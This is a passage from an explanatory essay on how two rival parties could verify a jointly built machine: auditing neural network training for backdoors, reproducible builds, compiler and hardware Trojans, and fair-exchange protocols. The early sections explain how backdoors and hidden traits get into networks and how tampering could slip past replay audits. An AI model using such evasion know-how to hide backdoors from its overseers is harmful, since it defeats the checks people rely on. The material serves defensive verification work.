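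Inspecting the weights may work better than reading the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that uses only a trained model's weights, and it identified the hidden trait in nearly every student. The paper also found that when an image generator used a student to interpret its instructions, the student's new favourite animal appeared more often in the pictures. However, nobody in these experiments tried to hide the trait from the test, as a hostile party would.

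### What joint training adds

B is better off if A and B train the network together, because they can then agree on the data and the training procedure, choose the random numbers jointly, and keep a record that lets each side repeat the training.

The random numbers are the easiest part. Goldwasser and colleagues named a coin-flipping protocol as one remedy for their own backdoors. As with the shared coin for a joint plan, A and B can each pick a large random number and add the two. So that neither can choose its number after seeing the other's, they first exchange fingerprints of the numbers and reveal the numbers only when both fingerprints have arrived. A public algorithm then generates all the random numbers for training, using a fixed number of the sum's final digits as its seed. B could force a new draw by refusing to reveal its number after seeing A's, but a few extra draws are far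 less useful than choosing the random numbers. Several of the backdoors described above, including the 2026 one for deep networks, depend on choosing them.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such checks deal only with a trainer who supplies computing power. If the trainer also supplies the expertise, the problem is considerably harder. B faces this harder problem if A understands neural networks much better and designs the training procedure. B can confirm that both sides followed the procedure but may still not know why A wanted it.

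The parties also need to know that the training was carried out as agreed, which they can't learn by watching the computers from outside. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem precisely. A trainer presents a transcript containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. The verifier has to determine whether this process really produced the final weights. The simplest test is to repeat the whole training run. Shavit's earlier paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), describes a test that takes less computation, in which the verifier starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats one segment of the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

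Exact comparison is difficult because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest runs of the same training can end with different weights. If A and B have to tolerate small differences, a cheater can hide tampering within them.

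Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, solved this by fixing the order of every operation. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, or word fragments, and released the data, checkpoints and tools needed to replay any step. Anyone can do so on an ordinary processor or graphics chip and get the same result to the last bit. The training ran about five times slower than a well-optimised version. The library that makes this possible is proprietary, which is a drawback for A and B, who would want to read all of it or write their own.

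Repeating a computation exactly should take less extra time on identical machines. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making a 7-billion-parameter model's training exactly repeatable on eight processors of one type added 1.6–8.2% to the running time. Some ways of splitting a larger model across many processors would add more.

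### How much of the training to repeat

Most auditing systems save work by repeating only a random sample of steps. In Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, the trainer has to seal its records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. Suppose training took N steps, k of them are bad, and the auditor checks s steps at random. The chance of picking at least one bad step is

1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × …], with s factors inside the brackets.

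If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 5% if there is one, about 23% if there are five and about 41% if there are ten. Xia and colleagues can improve on these odds by focusing on steps whose records seem unusual. This shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. It made the audit 38% longer for skipped steps, which did not look unusual. They also replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced the results exactly.

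In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined random replay with a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step. On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, checking 1% of the steps was enough to catch nearly every change to the data on the scale that known poisoning attacks require. Training took at most 19% longer in their main tests. But the faster version of their system assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a scrambled program running on the trainer's own computer, an assumption two hostile states would have no reason to accept.

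Random checks suit a client who can stop paying a dishonest supplier, but they are a poor basis for an irreversible hand-over, where one successful betrayal may be enough. Donaghy and colleagues note that a cheater can plant a backdoor with a few data points. A and B would do better to each train the whole network, at the same time and on identical machines, and compare fingerprints of the weights after every step. This doubles the computing bill, but it would immediately reveal a single altered step on either machine, as long as both machines do what they appear to do.

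Cryptography might one day make this repetition unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, so parties who are willing to show each other everything have less need of one. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, judge that proving the full training of a large language model this way is still impractical. Their system instead proves how well the finished network does on tests that the verifier picks after the weights are fixed. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic about full training. They estimate that a working demonstration is about 36 months away and would add roughly 2–10% to training costs.

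Even with a perfect record, B still has to judge the data. Xia and colleagues don't cover harmful data that the trainer openly declared, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an exact audit doesn't remove a model's biases. One person would need more than 2,000 years of nonstop reading to get through the 400 billion tokens used to train their fairly small model. B could have its own AI read them, but subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that reading is enough.

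A and B therefore have good reason to keep the network away from the most dangerous powers. They could let it propose actions and have a small program, proved correct, decide which ones M may carry out. That program could refuse any transfer above an agreed limit, or any use of weapons that both parties had ruled out. It couldn't make the network pursue their goals well, but it would keep a backdoor in the network from doing more damage than the limits allow. However, the limits would also stop M from acting freely in situations the parties hadn't foreseen, and they gave it a general goal so that it could.

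## Checking that the machine runs that program

A and B now have source code that both accept, and perhaps a proof that it meets their specification. A cheater could still interfere when a compiler turns the code into an executable (the file that M's processor will run), when somebody copies that file into M, or when somebody switches M on.

| Step | What a cheater could alter |
|---|---|
| A compiler translates the source code | The compiler, so that it adds instructions the source doesn't contain |
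| Other tools finish the executable | One of those tools, so that it edits the finished file |
| An engineer copies the executable into M | The file, by swapping it for another |
| M starts up | The firmware, which is software stored in M's parts that runs before the agreed program |
| M's chips execute the instructions | The circuits, so that they sometimes do something else |

Swapping the file is the easiest of these tricks to catch. Each party can read M's storage with its own equipment before installing it, and compare the file's fingerprint with the agreed executable's. But the parties first need an executable that both trust.

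### Two builds that match

Each party could compile the source code on its own computers and check that the two executables are identical. This requires a reproducible build, which *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines as one that anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can repeat to get the same files, bit for bit. Many builds don't meet this definition for harmless reasons. For example, a tool may write the time of day or the name of its working folder into the executable. A and B would have to remove even harmless differences, because a backdoor could hide among them.

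Debian is a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of software packages. In May 2026, its release team started blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. According to Levsen, 97.2% of the packages for the next release were reproducible on ordinary PC processors, and 512 source packages still had problems.

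Elsewhere the results are worse. Reproducible Builds (2026), a monthly report from the project that promotes the method, describes a study of 12,180 popular releases of Python software. Two automatic tools tried to rebuild them, and 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds matched the published files exactly. The report also covers 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. When researchers tried again, 17% would no longer build, mostly because some component had disappeared. Of the rest, 94% still matched.

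M's program will be new, so from the start A and B can choose tools that give repeatable results. The Android study suggests they should also keep a copy of every tool and component, in case they need to repeat the build years later.

### The compiler problem

Matching builds prove little if both parties use the same corrupt compiler, because both will get the same corrupt executable. Reading the compiler's source code may not reveal the problem. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use an older version to compile the new one, so a backdoor in the old version can pass to the new one without appearing in the source code.

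Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this problem famous in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which begins with a harmless case. Suppose programmers want a C compiler to translate "\v" into a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source, compile it, and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" into 11. The number is no longer in the source, but every later version of the compiler will inherit it.

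Thompson used the same method to preserve a backdoor:

1. He added code that made the compiler recognise Unix's login program and compile it so that it would also accept a password he knew.
2. He added more code that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both additions again.
3. He compiled the altered source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both additions from the source.

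Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another corrupt compiler, which put the backdoor into the login program. If A has such a compiler, it could make M transfer everything to A on a certain date, and B could read the source of both M and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

A's compiler would have to recognise M's source code. A can prepare for this before anyone has written the code, because A will help write it and can include a distinctive line for the compiler to detect.

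In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell described a compiler trapdoor that maintains itself, in a security review for the US Air Force. In 2009, researchers found a virus that infected Delphi compilers, which then infected every program they compiled.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this kind of backdoor from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let K be the compiler that A and B want to use, and let T be a different compiler that can translate K's source code. If K's makers compiled it from its own source, the test has four steps:

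1. Compile K's source with K, and check that the result is identical to K.
2. Compile K's source with T. Call the result K1.
3. Compile K's source with K1. Call the result K2.
4. Compare K2 with K, bit for bit.

A corrupt compiler can pass step 1, which only checks that timestamps and the like won't spoil the later comparison. In step 2, K1 will almost certainly contain different instructions from K, because T translates differently. But if K is honest, K and K1 are translations of the same source, so they produce the same output when they compile that source. K's output is K, as step 1 confirmed, and K1's output is K2, so K2 and K must be identical.

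Suppose K contains a hidden backdoor that is absent from its source. T should then produce a K1 without the backdoor, and K1 should produce a K2 without it. K2 then differs from K, and the comparison reveals the difference.

The compiler must give the same output every time it gets the same input, and T must translate K's source correctly. T must also have no backdoor that would affect this test, though it can be slow or even corrupt in some unrelated way. An attacker has to corrupt both K and T to escape detection.

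A and B don't have to agree on T. B can run the test with a compiler it wrote in secret, and A can do the same with its own. If both tests reproduce K, each party has evidence that doesn't depend on the other's honesty. They could also use compilers that somebody released long before their negotiations began.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted compiler, which the test exposed. A match shows only that K corresponds to its source code. If the source contains a backdoor, K2 will contain it too, so the parties still have to read the source.

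### A backdoor that doesn't need a compiler

Thompson warned that instead of the compiler, he could have chosen another program that handles programs, such as a loader. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed that the attack works with strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from an executable after compilation.

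The researchers tested the attack on NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system. NixOS builds its tools from source, but it starts from some ready-made executables, called the seed. The researchers altered one program in the seed, strip. Each time the build produced a new strip from clean source, the old copy processed it and passed the alteration on. The final copy then altered other programs. In a complete graphical installer, 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that a user can start by typing a command carried the alteration. The exception was the Firefox browser, whose build instructions skip strip. Everything built correctly, and the installer passed all its functional tests.

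Applying Wheeler's test to the compiler alone would miss this, because the same corrupt strip would process both K and K2. Two matching builds would also miss it if both started from the same seed. Wheeler anticipated attacks on other tools, and his remedy was to treat all the suspect software as one big "compiler" and repeat the test on a separate trusted system. B would then need a whole set of tools that A had no chance to alter, instead of one independent compiler.

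### Starting from a few hundred bytes

The parties could also reduce the amount of ready-made executable code they have to trust. Linux distributions usually start from about 250 MB of it, which is far too much to inspect. The Linux distribution Guix can now build its tools starting from hex0, a tiny program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and outputs the bytes they represent.

The seed was 357 bytes long when its developers announced it on GNU's bug tracker. That is 714 hexadecimal digits, few enough for engineers from both sides to check and enter by hand. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler, then better compilers, and eventually GCC. *bootstrapping journey* describes a similar chain in StageX, which starts from 181 bytes and reaches GCC 13.

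This method gives an attacker almost no place to hide a ready-made backdoor, but A and B must read a lot of source code, because any tool along the way could still have a backdoor in its source. If M's program is small, they could stop at one of the early compilers. They could also avoid having to trust a compiler by proving a theorem about the executable's instructions, as Appel and colleagues did for memory safety.

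A and B also have to trust whatever the seed runs on. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* lists the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as remaining work. A and B could run the first steps without a kernel, but they would still have to trust the machine's chips.

### What a hardware Trojan can look like

A and B can't read a chip the way they read a file. Unlike honest copies of software, honestly made chips differ from one another because manufacturing leaves small defects. Wheeler notes that this makes it hard to define when two chips are "equal". Manufacturers may also change a layout without telling its designers, and one chip passing inspection doesn't guarantee that the next one from the same factory would pass.

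You can learn even less from the outside of a chip. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, dissolved the cases of memory cards that were supposedly all the same product from the same brand, and found many different arrangements of chips inside. Huang and Sean Cross later built an open-source laptop. According to bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, they learned that no modern computer can start without several pieces of closed-source firmware, which run before the owner's code.

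Published demonstrations suggest that a hardware Trojan can be extremely small. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) designed one that needs as little as a single logic gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit, and manufactured a processor containing it. An ordinary program written to trigger the Trojan could take full control of the processor. A varied set of normal test programs never triggered it.

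Other Trojans add no circuitry. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that someone could sabotage a circuit just by changing its doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. One of their examples was a random number generator whose output became predictable to the attacker but still passed its tests. Most forms of inspection can't detect such changes, according to Huang (2023), *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. Huang includes electron microscopes, which is slightly too strong, because Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues saw doping changes with one in 2014, though they had to know what to look for and prepare the chip accordingly.

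Inspectors do better when an alteration changes the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues had one team make 40 small changes to the designs of four chips and another team look for them by comparing the designs with electron microscope images of the chips. The second team found 37. The three it missed were all on the most modern chip, which had the smallest features.

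### Where a proof stops

A proof that the program is correct can't rule out any of this. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *BP* that a formal proof applies to a mathematical model of a system and doesn't show that the real system matches the model.

For example, in models of computer memory, the contents of a cell normally change only when the program writes to that cell. In many real memory chips, a program can flip bits in one row by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly, which is called a row-hammer attack. Suppose M uses a single bit to record whether B has delivered its gold. Even with a correct proof that no instruction sets this bit unless B has delivered, B could still flip it by making M read nearby cells repeatedly.

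Murray and van Oorschot's other example is Spectre, a weakness that became public in January 2018. Processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next and running them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the guess can leave traces that an attacker can use to work out secrets. A model that left out guessing would have missed Spectre, and nobody knows which other features of a modern processor a model should include.

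A may therefore not need a Trojan. If A knows of a flaw in an ordinary chip and B doesn't, A can suggest that chip for M and exploit the flaw later. Proofs are still useful, because they let B spend its effort on the hardware. One researcher on seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, said that the proof removed 7,500 lines of code from the places where an attacker might look.

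### Chips that are easier to check

A and B have several ways to get hardware that is harder to tamper with or easier to inspect.

**Buying parts together.** The parties could buy ordinary chips from shops they pick at random. To be sure of tampering with M, A would have to alter every chip of that type on the market or know in advance which chip they would choose. Random buying works well against a firm that can bribe one supplier, but less well against a state whose factories make most of the world's supply. It doesn't protect against accidental flaws that A has kept secret.

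**Old or simple processors.** A popular processor of the 1970s had about 3,500 transistors, each large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and its makers could not have known about M. Researchers on warhead inspection have proposed using such processors for these reasons. These processors are far too slow to run a neural network, but one might be able to run the small, proved program that decides which of the network's proposals M may carry out.

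**Reprogrammable chips.** A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a grid of identical components that the owner can configure to act as almost any circuit. *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (Somlo, 2019) uses one as the processor of a computer that anyone can build from published designs. The factory can't know where on the grid the most sensitive part of the processor will be, so it doesn't know where to put a Trojan. The regular pattern should also make the chip easier to inspect under a microscope. The computer can rebuild its own configuration without another machine, though slowly, as Somlo set out to demonstrate in *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down*.

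Somlo argues that a Trojan in the FPGA could at worst make the computer stop working. This seems too optimistic if A knows the design beforehand, because the chip could then recognise it, as Thompson's compiler recognised the login program. A and B could make this harder by choosing the circuit's layout at random after they buy the chips.

**Inspecting chips.** Electron microscopes can show the smallest transistors, but inspectors must first strip away the layers above them, which destroys the chip. An X-ray method leaves the chip intact but needs an X-ray source the size of a building. If the parties send a chip away for inspection, they also have to make sure that the same chip comes back.

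Huang's solution relies on silicon being transparent to infrared light at wavelengths slightly longer than people can see. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, shone infrared light on the back of a chip that was already on its circuit board, and photographed the circuits through the silicon. A and B could use this method to examine M's actual chip after they have assembled M, and again just before the hand-over.

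Each pixel in one of Huang's pictures covers about 1.67 micrometres, while a logic gate in a fairly modern chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera can identify blocks of memory and other large structures but not individual gates. Huang proposes combining it with a self-test built into the chip. A small Trojan would disrupt the self-test, and one that could fake the right answers would need enough extra circuitry to show up in the photograph. Huang estimates that the self-test would have to keep track of only a few bits to make a Trojan visible, but the calculation is rough and nobody has yet tested it against a determined attacker. The method also requires a chip whose back is exposed, and works best if the chip's design is public.

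### A slow chip that checks a fast one

A and B could check a fast chip's answers instead of looking for Trojans in the chip. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed pairing two application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips made for one task. An advanced factory that nobody trusts makes the fast chip, which computes each answer and a proof that it is right. A trusted factory with much older equipment makes the slow chip, which checks the proofs.

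This can save work because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For instance, suppose the fast chip multiplies two grids of numbers, X and Y, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and says the product is Z. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The slow chip can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, and check whether

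Z × r = X × (Y × r)

Each check takes about three million multiplications. If Z is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. After 20 checks with fresh random lists, a wrong Z has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all, and the slow chip has done about 6% of the original work. The fast chip must commit to Z before it receives the lists.

Wahby and colleagues used a more general method, which covers long calculations built from layers of additions and multiplications. It catches a wrong answer whether a Trojan, a design flaw or a cosmic ray caused it. But producing the proofs takes far more work than the computation itself. The pair of chips outperforms a trusted slow chip alone only if the advanced factory's technology is much better than the trusted factory's and the calculation is large and regular.

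The checks also don't stop the fast chip from leaking secrets or returning no answer. A and B still need one trusted chip, and making it may be the best use for a production line that both can watch. A factory with old equipment makes chips with larger features, so the factory is easier to monitor and its chips are easier to inspect.

### Building twenty and taking nineteen apart

If the best way to inspect a device destroys it, A and B can build several, choose one at random for M, and take the rest apart. Suppose they build 20 and inspection is perfect. If A has altered one device, the alteration escapes detection only if they choose that device for M, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. If A has altered two or more, inspection will find at least one of them.

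Real inspections miss things. Let n be the number of devices, k the number that A has altered, and d the chance that inspecting an altered device reveals the alteration. A succeeds if M gets an altered device and the inspectors miss the other k − 1, which has the probability

(k/n) × (1 − d)^(k − 1)

For 20 devices, A's chance of success is as follows.

| Devices altered | Perfect inspection | Inspection catches 50% | Inspection catches 10% |
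|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.6% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0002% | 13.5% |

If A alters all 20 devices and each inspection has a 10% chance of catching an alteration, the inspectors miss the alterations in all 19 devices they inspect with probability 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. A does better by altering about half of the devices, because the inspectors then have fewer altered devices to find.

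Once inspections catch at least half of the alterations, A can't do better than to alter a single device. From then on, the parties can reduce A's chance of success only by building more devices, not by using better microscopes. To bring that chance down to one in a thousand, they would need 1,000 devices if inspections catch at least half of the alterations, or nearly 3,900 if inspections catch only 10%.

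These figures assume that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting an alteration. If A alters every device in the same way and the microscope can't see that kind of alteration, 19 inspections are no better than one. Suppose "10%" instead means a 10% chance that the method works on A's Trojan at all. Then if A alters all 20 devices, it succeeds 90% of the time, not 13.5%.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on the stakes. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, A gets 3 from an honest agreement and 1 if the deal collapses because B finds the Trojan. With a 5% chance of success, A gains on average by trying to cheat only if success is worth more than 41 to A. With a 19.4% chance, the threshold is about 11. Control of everything B owns could easily be worth more than 41.

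### Cut-and-choose

Cryptographers call this kind of sampling cut-and-choose, after how two children share a cake when one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. Suppose A has to give B some scrambled data and B can't tell whether A prepared it correctly. A prepares many scrambled copies, B picks some at random, and A reveals how it made those. If the copies B picked are all correct, B uses the rest.

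Using several of the remaining copies instead of just one makes cheating much less likely to succeed. A and B could do this with devices too. They inspect 10 of the 20 at random, install the other 10 in M, and have M follow the majority of their outputs. To control M, A needs at least six altered devices among the 10 installed and none among the 10 inspected. A's best option is to alter exactly six, and the probability that all six end up in M is 210/38,760, or about 0.5%.

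The parties could also let M act only when all 10 devices agree. A would then have to alter 10 devices and have exactly those 10 installed in M, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. But a single altered device, which has an even chance of being installed, could stop M from acting by disagreeing with the others.

The comparison with cryptography is less favourable when inspections are poor. When A reveals how it scrambled some data, B can check every bit, but a chip that B has taken apart may still contain a Trojan that B missed. If A alters all 20 devices and each inspection has a 10% chance of detecting the change, all 10 inspections miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. All 10 devices in M can then give the same wrong answer, so voting doesn't help, and A has a better chance of success than it would against 19 inspections. A and B should therefore buy the devices from several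 makers who are unlikely to cooperate, just as they would use unrelated compilers in Wheeler's test.

### Whose microscope?

All these inspections depend on instruments, and most modern instruments contain computers. According to Wheeler, Thompson's attack also corrupted the debugger, which programmers might have used to examine the altered executable. A microscope's computer could similarly be programmed to detect a particular chip and display a picture that hides any tampering, so neither party can rely on the other's microscope.

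Taking devices apart makes this problem easier, because nobody needs those devices to work afterwards. B can take 10 of the 19 spare devices to its own laboratory, and A can take the other nine. B doesn't have to trust A's laboratory, and if inspection is perfect, B is no worse off ignoring A's results. If A altered one device, it still succeeds only if that device goes into M, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. If A altered two, one must go into M and the other must be among the nine A takes, which has a probability of 2/20 × 9/19, or about 4.7%. B's best chance of cheating A is slightly higher, about 5.3%, because A inspects one device fewer.

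The parties can't divide up the device in M, so both have to examine it in place. An infrared camera suits this because each party can bring its own and the light is unlikely to damage the chip. They must also both keep the device in sight from the moment they choose it.

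## Transferring control to the finished machine

When M is ready, A and B still have their weapons, and the agreement requires both to give them up. If A does so first, B can keep its own. A commenter on Wei Dai's post about joint machines raised this objection in July 2009, arguing that a party shouldn't commit itself to cooperating until it has verified that the other has been replaced. The exception would be an atomic transfer, in which either both parties change over or neither does, but the commenter couldn't see how to arrange one, so one party would have to go first.

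### Making it safe to go first

Wei Dai replied that the parties don't need an atomic transfer if neither can lose by transferring. They could give M three rules:

- If only A transfers its resources, M acts exactly as A would have acted.
- If only B transfers its resources, M acts exactly as B would have acted.
- If both transfer, M carries out the agreement.

As in the construction-service game, a party that transfers its weapons when the other does not still gets 1, so either can go first without knowing what the other will do.

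Transferring control to M works only if M manages A's weapons as well as A did. But M's program contains A's way of making decisions, and B has read it. A could have changed its plans if it had kept its weapons, but M has to follow the version that B read. If B doesn't transfer control too, it can work out M's every reaction in advance, so the transfer puts A at a disadvantage.

The simpler fallback is to return A's weapons if B fails to transfer its own. This avoids the problem, but A must still be running to take the weapons back. A should therefore hand over its weapons first and shut down only when M confirms that it has B's weapons too. In the meantime, A is unarmed and depends on M for protection.

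M also has to recognise when B has failed to transfer. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner (2003), in *Fair Exchange*, point out that on a network with no limit on delays, one party can't tell whether the other has stopped cooperating or its message is just slow. M would have the same trouble with a late convoy. The parties can set a deadline after which M returns whatever it has received, so that an honest party held up by a storm can try again. Mistaking an incomplete transfer for a complete one would be much worse, because M would then scrap all of A's weapons while B still had some.

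B must also be unable to take M by force. Before the transfer, B may not have known where all of A's weapons were. Afterwards, one machine controls them, and B's engineers know its location, circuits and code. B gets 3 if it transfers its own weapons. Suppose it instead attacks M, and gets 5 if the attack succeeds and 1 if it fails. If the probability of success is q, B gets 1 + 4q on average by attacking, which is more than 3 when q is above one half. A could make an attack harder by leaving its weapons in its own bunkers and giving M only the power to fire or disable them. But A's soldiers might then take them back, so B would object.

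### Fair exchange and fair coins

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in the exchange of digital goods. According to the definition quoted in *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022), an exchange is fair if either each player ends up with the item it expects or neither learns anything more about the other's item. In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party.

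Their argument, as Pagnia and colleagues present it, starts with A and B exchanging secret files by sending messages back and forth. Suppose A first has enough information to reconstruct B's file in round 10. B will send the message that makes this possible only if it already has enough information to reconstruct A's file from an earlier round. But then B could have stopped after that earlier round, leaving A without B's file, so the exchange was not fair.

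Faster or more reliable messages don't remove the need for a trusted party in fair exchange. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (Garbinato and Rickebusch, 2010) assumes a network with predictable timing and still finds that fair exchange requires a specific participant whom everyone trusts beforehand.

Even tossing a coin is difficult. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) considers two parties who try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages. At each point, each party has a default bit that it will settle on if the other stops responding. The two defaults are independent before the first message and should match after the last one, so they must become linked during the exchange.

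A cheater can exploit this by following the protocol up to some round and then checking its own default. If it likes the value, it sends one more message and quits. Otherwise it quits at once. Cleve averaged the effects of 4r + 1 quitting strategies against a protocol with r rounds and showed that at least one of them must bias the honest party's bit. Moran, Naor and Segev (2009), in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, give the minimum bias as 1/(8r + 2). With 10 rounds, a cheater can raise the probability of one result from 50% to at least 51.2%. With 100 rounds, the minimum shift is about 0.12 percentage points.

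No encryption method can remove this bias, because the cheater creates it just by choosing when to leave. Moran and colleagues came close to the limit with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant.

*On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) notes that such limits also apply to other joint calculations, including XOR, which outputs 1 if two secret bits differ and 0 if they match. If A and B each choose a bit at random, the XOR of their bits is a fair coin toss, so a perfectly fair way to compute XOR would contradict Cleve's theorem.

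Cleve's limit does less harm when A and B want opposite results and M already holds their resources, because M can then count a party who quits as having lost the toss.

### M as the trusted third party

None of these theorems rules out a hand-over to M, because M is the third party they require. Pagnia and colleagues explain that trusting a third party means knowing which protocol it runs, which takes detailed inspection of its code as well as secured hardware. Ordinary customers leave that work to experts, but A and B have done it themselves while building M.

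It also matters that M is a single machine. *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules* (Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues, 2005) gives each party its own tamper-proof device running certified software. The devices trust one another, but they have to communicate through their owners' computers, which can drop messages. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee a fair exchange in this setting if half of the owners may be dishonest, which for two parties means just one of them.

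The two parties could still make cheating unlikely to succeed. Their devices exchange dummy messages for a secret, random number of rounds before making the real decision. A cheater who drops a message during the dummy rounds cancels the exchange for both parties. The probability of an unfair result is inversely proportional to the average number of rounds.

The two machines in a mutual replacement, A' and B', would be in much the same position as these devices. M doesn't have to exchange messages with another machine before it decides, but if M controls distant weapons by radio, a party that can block the signal may be able to stop M from carrying out half of its decision.

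### Calling an arbiter only when something goes wrong

In an "optimistic" protocol, the two parties exchange items directly and call a third party only if one of them fails to deliver. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes the alternative, sending everything through the third party, as foolproof but extremely costly. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an optimistic protocol for digital signatures in which either player can always force a prompt and fair ending without the other's help.

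Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (2003) that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a player who waits for the other instead of calling the arbiter gives the other an advantage, because the other can then choose for a while whether the deal goes through. If A has committed to selling B a mine, B could use that time to look for a cheaper one.

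A and B could build M as an arbiter of this kind and keep most of their resources. But an arbiter can fix a failed exchange only if it can cancel what one party delivered, produce what the other withheld, or compensate the victim. M can cancel a payment in its own accounts or release a password that B deposited with it, but it can't recover a gold bar from B's vault unless it is stronger than B's guards. For physical goods, M would need to hold a deposit large enough to compensate the victim, so the parties would still have to hand over some resources to M, though perhaps fewer.

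Unlike messages, physical goods can be exchanged simultaneously. A and B can put gold in one drawer and silver in another, and connect the drawers so that neither opens without the other. The proofs about messages don't apply to this device, because the drawers open together and so neither party has to send anything first. The parties would still have to inspect the device, which would be a very simple joint machine. The goods must also be in one place, so this method wouldn't work for weapons on different continents.

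### Transferring a little at a time

Two parties can also make an exchange approximately fair by releasing their secrets gradually. Suppose A and B each have a secret key and reveal it one bit at a time. If B quits early, it is at most one bit ahead, so it has about half as many possible keys left to try as A does. This advantage is small only if both have similar computers. If B's computer is a thousand times faster, B can quit as soon as it can feasibly search the remaining keys, when A would still need about ten more bits to do the same. B can then find A's key while A is still searching.

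Gradual exchange of physical goods can fail because the buyer has no reason to make the last payment. Suppose A sells B ten crates, one at a time, and B pays 8 for each crate after receiving it. Each crate is worth 10 to B, so B gains 2 per crate. Early on, B pays because it wants the remaining crates. After the tenth crate, it has nothing to gain by paying. A foresees this and won't send the tenth crate. That makes the ninth crate the last, so A won't send that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier crate, so the exchange never starts.

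The exchange can still work if B would lose something by cheating. For instance, if B would lose a reputation worth 1, A can make the last crate so small that its price is below 1. Sandholm (1999) included a planner for such exchanges in eMediator, an electronic commerce server. The planner divides an exchange into chunks so that anonymous parties can trade without anyone to enforce the deal.

Transferring resources to the machine visibly and gradually, as someone in the 2009 thread suggested, can limit how much the parties lose to treachery and gives them a chance at each step to check that the machine does what they expect. It doesn't remove the risk. As a reply pointed out, if the parties can avoid losing any fraction of the resources, they can also transfer everything at once, and if they can't, they still risk losing something.

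Even if the steps are equal, the later ones are more dangerous, though. If A and B each have ten weapons and A transfers one first, it has nine against B's ten. If they continue this way, A's last transfer leaves it with none against B's one. M should therefore keep the weapons it receives and scrap them only after the last has arrived. Then, when A has none left and B has one, M has 19.

Some assets can't be transferred in steps. Suppose A owns a satellite network worth 100, which has a single control centre, and B owns ten weapons worth 10 each. B could transfer five weapons, then A could transfer the network, and then B could transfer the other five. B would have 50 more at risk than A just before the network is transferred, and A would have 50 more at risk than B just after. No other order keeps the difference below 50 throughout. The parties could avoid this imbalance by dividing the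 network's control key so that neither holds all of it, provided that no complete copy survives.

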